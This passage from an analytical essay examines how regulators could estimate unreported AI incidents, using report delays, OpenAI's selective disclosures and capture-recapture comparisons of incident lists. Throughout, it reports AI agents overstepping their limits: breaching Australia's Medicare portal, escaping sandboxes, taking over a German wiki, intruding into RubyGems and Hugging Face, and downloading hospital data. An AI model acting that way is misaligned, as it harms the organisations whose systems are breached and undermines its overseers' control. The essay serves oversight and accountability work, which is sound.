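A count of June's incidents taken at the end of July misses any that are reported later. Suppose two developers each had 20 incidents in June, and by the end of August one had found and reported 18 and the other only 6. If an analyst assumed that both reported equally fast, the slower developer would have 6 or fewer of the 24 reports by chance about 1% of the time, so the analyst would flag it although it had hidden nothing. The analyst can reduce this problem by waiting several months before comparing, or by estimating from past cases how many reports are still to come.

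Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed chronology of the first case, based on emails and texts that the Australian government released. An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency did not see the message until the next day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

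According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the case was also missing from a batch of reports OpenAI published on 16 September. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a slower publication track, so at any time its public list probably lacks some of the cases that matter most to outsiders.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". This could be true, but a developer that wanted to delay could offer the same explanation. If SB 53 had covered the breach, its 15-day limit would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

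Some of the distortion comes from OpenAI's rules for choosing what to publish. It prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These are sensible priorities for researchers, but they make the number of reports a poor measure of the number of incidents. A developer with 500 incidents of four kinds might publish four reports, while one with six incidents of five kinds might publish five. Reports also vary in how much they cover. One of OpenAI's describes 27 altered summaries, and another a single answer to a question about lakes.

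OpenAI has said that its reports are not a complete account and do not show how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

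The published cases are a tiny selection of the incidents under investigation. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands. Most are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). A regulator that asked for all of them would need a way to separate serious cases from harmless ones, and if developers sorted them by different rules, their counts would again not be comparable.

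OpenAI's count is also high partly because it searched for incidents. A developer that never reviews its agents' past activity discovers fewer incidents, and California's law doesn't require it to report those it hasn't discovered. Comparing counts therefore favours developers that monitor their models badly. Regulators could instead ask each developer how many runs it reviewed and compare incidents per reviewed run.

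Other companies' silence was misleading as well. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that this did not mean other developers had had none. Meta later publicised cases in which its systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. This sequence fits separate decisions by each company as well as it fits the collapse of an agreement to stay silent. As with the Nasdaq dealers, publicity would have made each company reconsider what it could safely keep quiet.

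OpenAI plans to work out more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Common criteria would make incident counts easier to compare. They would also give developers a shared reason to omit the same incidents, so a regulator would need to check what the criteria exclude before treating matching omissions as suspicious.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists.

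Suppose one list contains 30 incidents and another contains 20, with 12 in common. The first list includes 12 of the 20 incidents on the second, or 60%. If the lists are independent, the first should also include about 60% of all incidents, so its 30 entries imply a total of 50. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents with m in common,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, and about 12 more appear on neither. An analyst can estimate this number by multiplying the 18 incidents found only on the first list by the 8 found only on the second, then dividing by the 12 found on both.

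Chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 7, but dependence between the lists can cause a much larger error. If there were 100 incidents, independent lists of this size would share about 6. If both compilers relied on the same newspapers, their lists might easily share 12, and the formula would then give 50. If the lists tend to cover different incidents, the overlap is smaller and the estimate is too high.

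An independent third list can expose dependence between the first two. Suppose 100 incidents occurred and the third list contains 40 of them. Of those 40, 12 are also on the first list, 8 are on the second and 5 are on both. If the first two lists were independent of each other, only about 2.4 of the 40 would appear on both on average, and an overlap of 5 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The first list has 30 incidents, so comparing it with the third gives an estimated total of 30 × 40 / 12 = 100, which is correct. It is hard to know whether the third list is independent, however, since all three might miss the same incidents.

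Analysts also have to match the entries correctly. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compared one trial's records of serious adverse events before and after monitors checked them. It found 29 events only in the original data and 36 only in the checked version. If the two records had 200 events in common, the formula would estimate that about 5 more were missing from both. But the researchers warned that variations in recording and free-text entries made the records hard to compare. In the earlier example, an analyst who missed 4 of the 12 matches would estimate 75 incidents instead of 50.

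AI incidents are hard to match for a similar reason. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website. OpenAI did not name the website, so an analyst with a government's own list of intrusions could not be sure whether the incident was on it.

### Lists of AI incidents

The best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely mainly on news reports, and the OECD's AI incidents monitor, which uses software to extract incidents from news articles. Because both draw on the press, their overlap gives little information about how many incidents the press missed.

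Company disclosures are not independent of the press either. Journalists report what companies publish, and OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If newspapers covered all 20 of a company's disclosures along with 10 other incidents, the formula would give 30 × 20 / 20 = 30, implying that no incidents remained unreported, whatever the true total was.

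A regulator can do better, because journalists cannot see the reports in its confidential files. It can take the incidents that victims or journalists discovered on their own and count how many the developer had already reported privately. Suppose the developer had reported 20 incidents, including 4 of the 10 that victims later discovered. Its reporting rate is then about 40%, which implies a total of about 50 incidents. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 12% to 74%, which corresponds to a total between about 27 and 164.

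The estimate is probably still too low. Incidents that victims notice tend to be conspicuous, and a developer is more likely to report an incident that it expects to become public. Some incidents also leave no trace that a victim would notice. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal only after OpenAI's email. The estimated total also leaves out any type of incident that no list could include.

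This method can still detect uniform under-reporting, which a comparison of counts would miss. If all five developers hide half of their incidents, each will have reported only about half of the incidents that victims found. The regulator would learn that the whole industry under-reports, but it would need other evidence to tell whether the developers had agreed to do so or shared a habit of treating such incidents as too minor to report.

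California could also use reports from the public and from employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation when they report serious risks. Employees may report precisely the incidents their employer left out, which would make the overlap small and the estimated total too high. But an incident that several employees describe and their company never reported is useful evidence on its own. Outsiders will not be able to repeat these comparisons, because the state's annual summaries will not identify the incidents or the developers. The state could publish the number of matches between its lists without naming anyone.

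Evaluators who work inside a developer could measure its reporting more directly. They could stage 20 incidents in its test systems without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many reach the company's incident log. If 12 did, the log would probably contain about 60% of similar real incidents. This would reveal poor monitoring, but to find out how many logged incidents the company withheld from the regulator, the evaluators would have to compare the log with the reports the regulator received.
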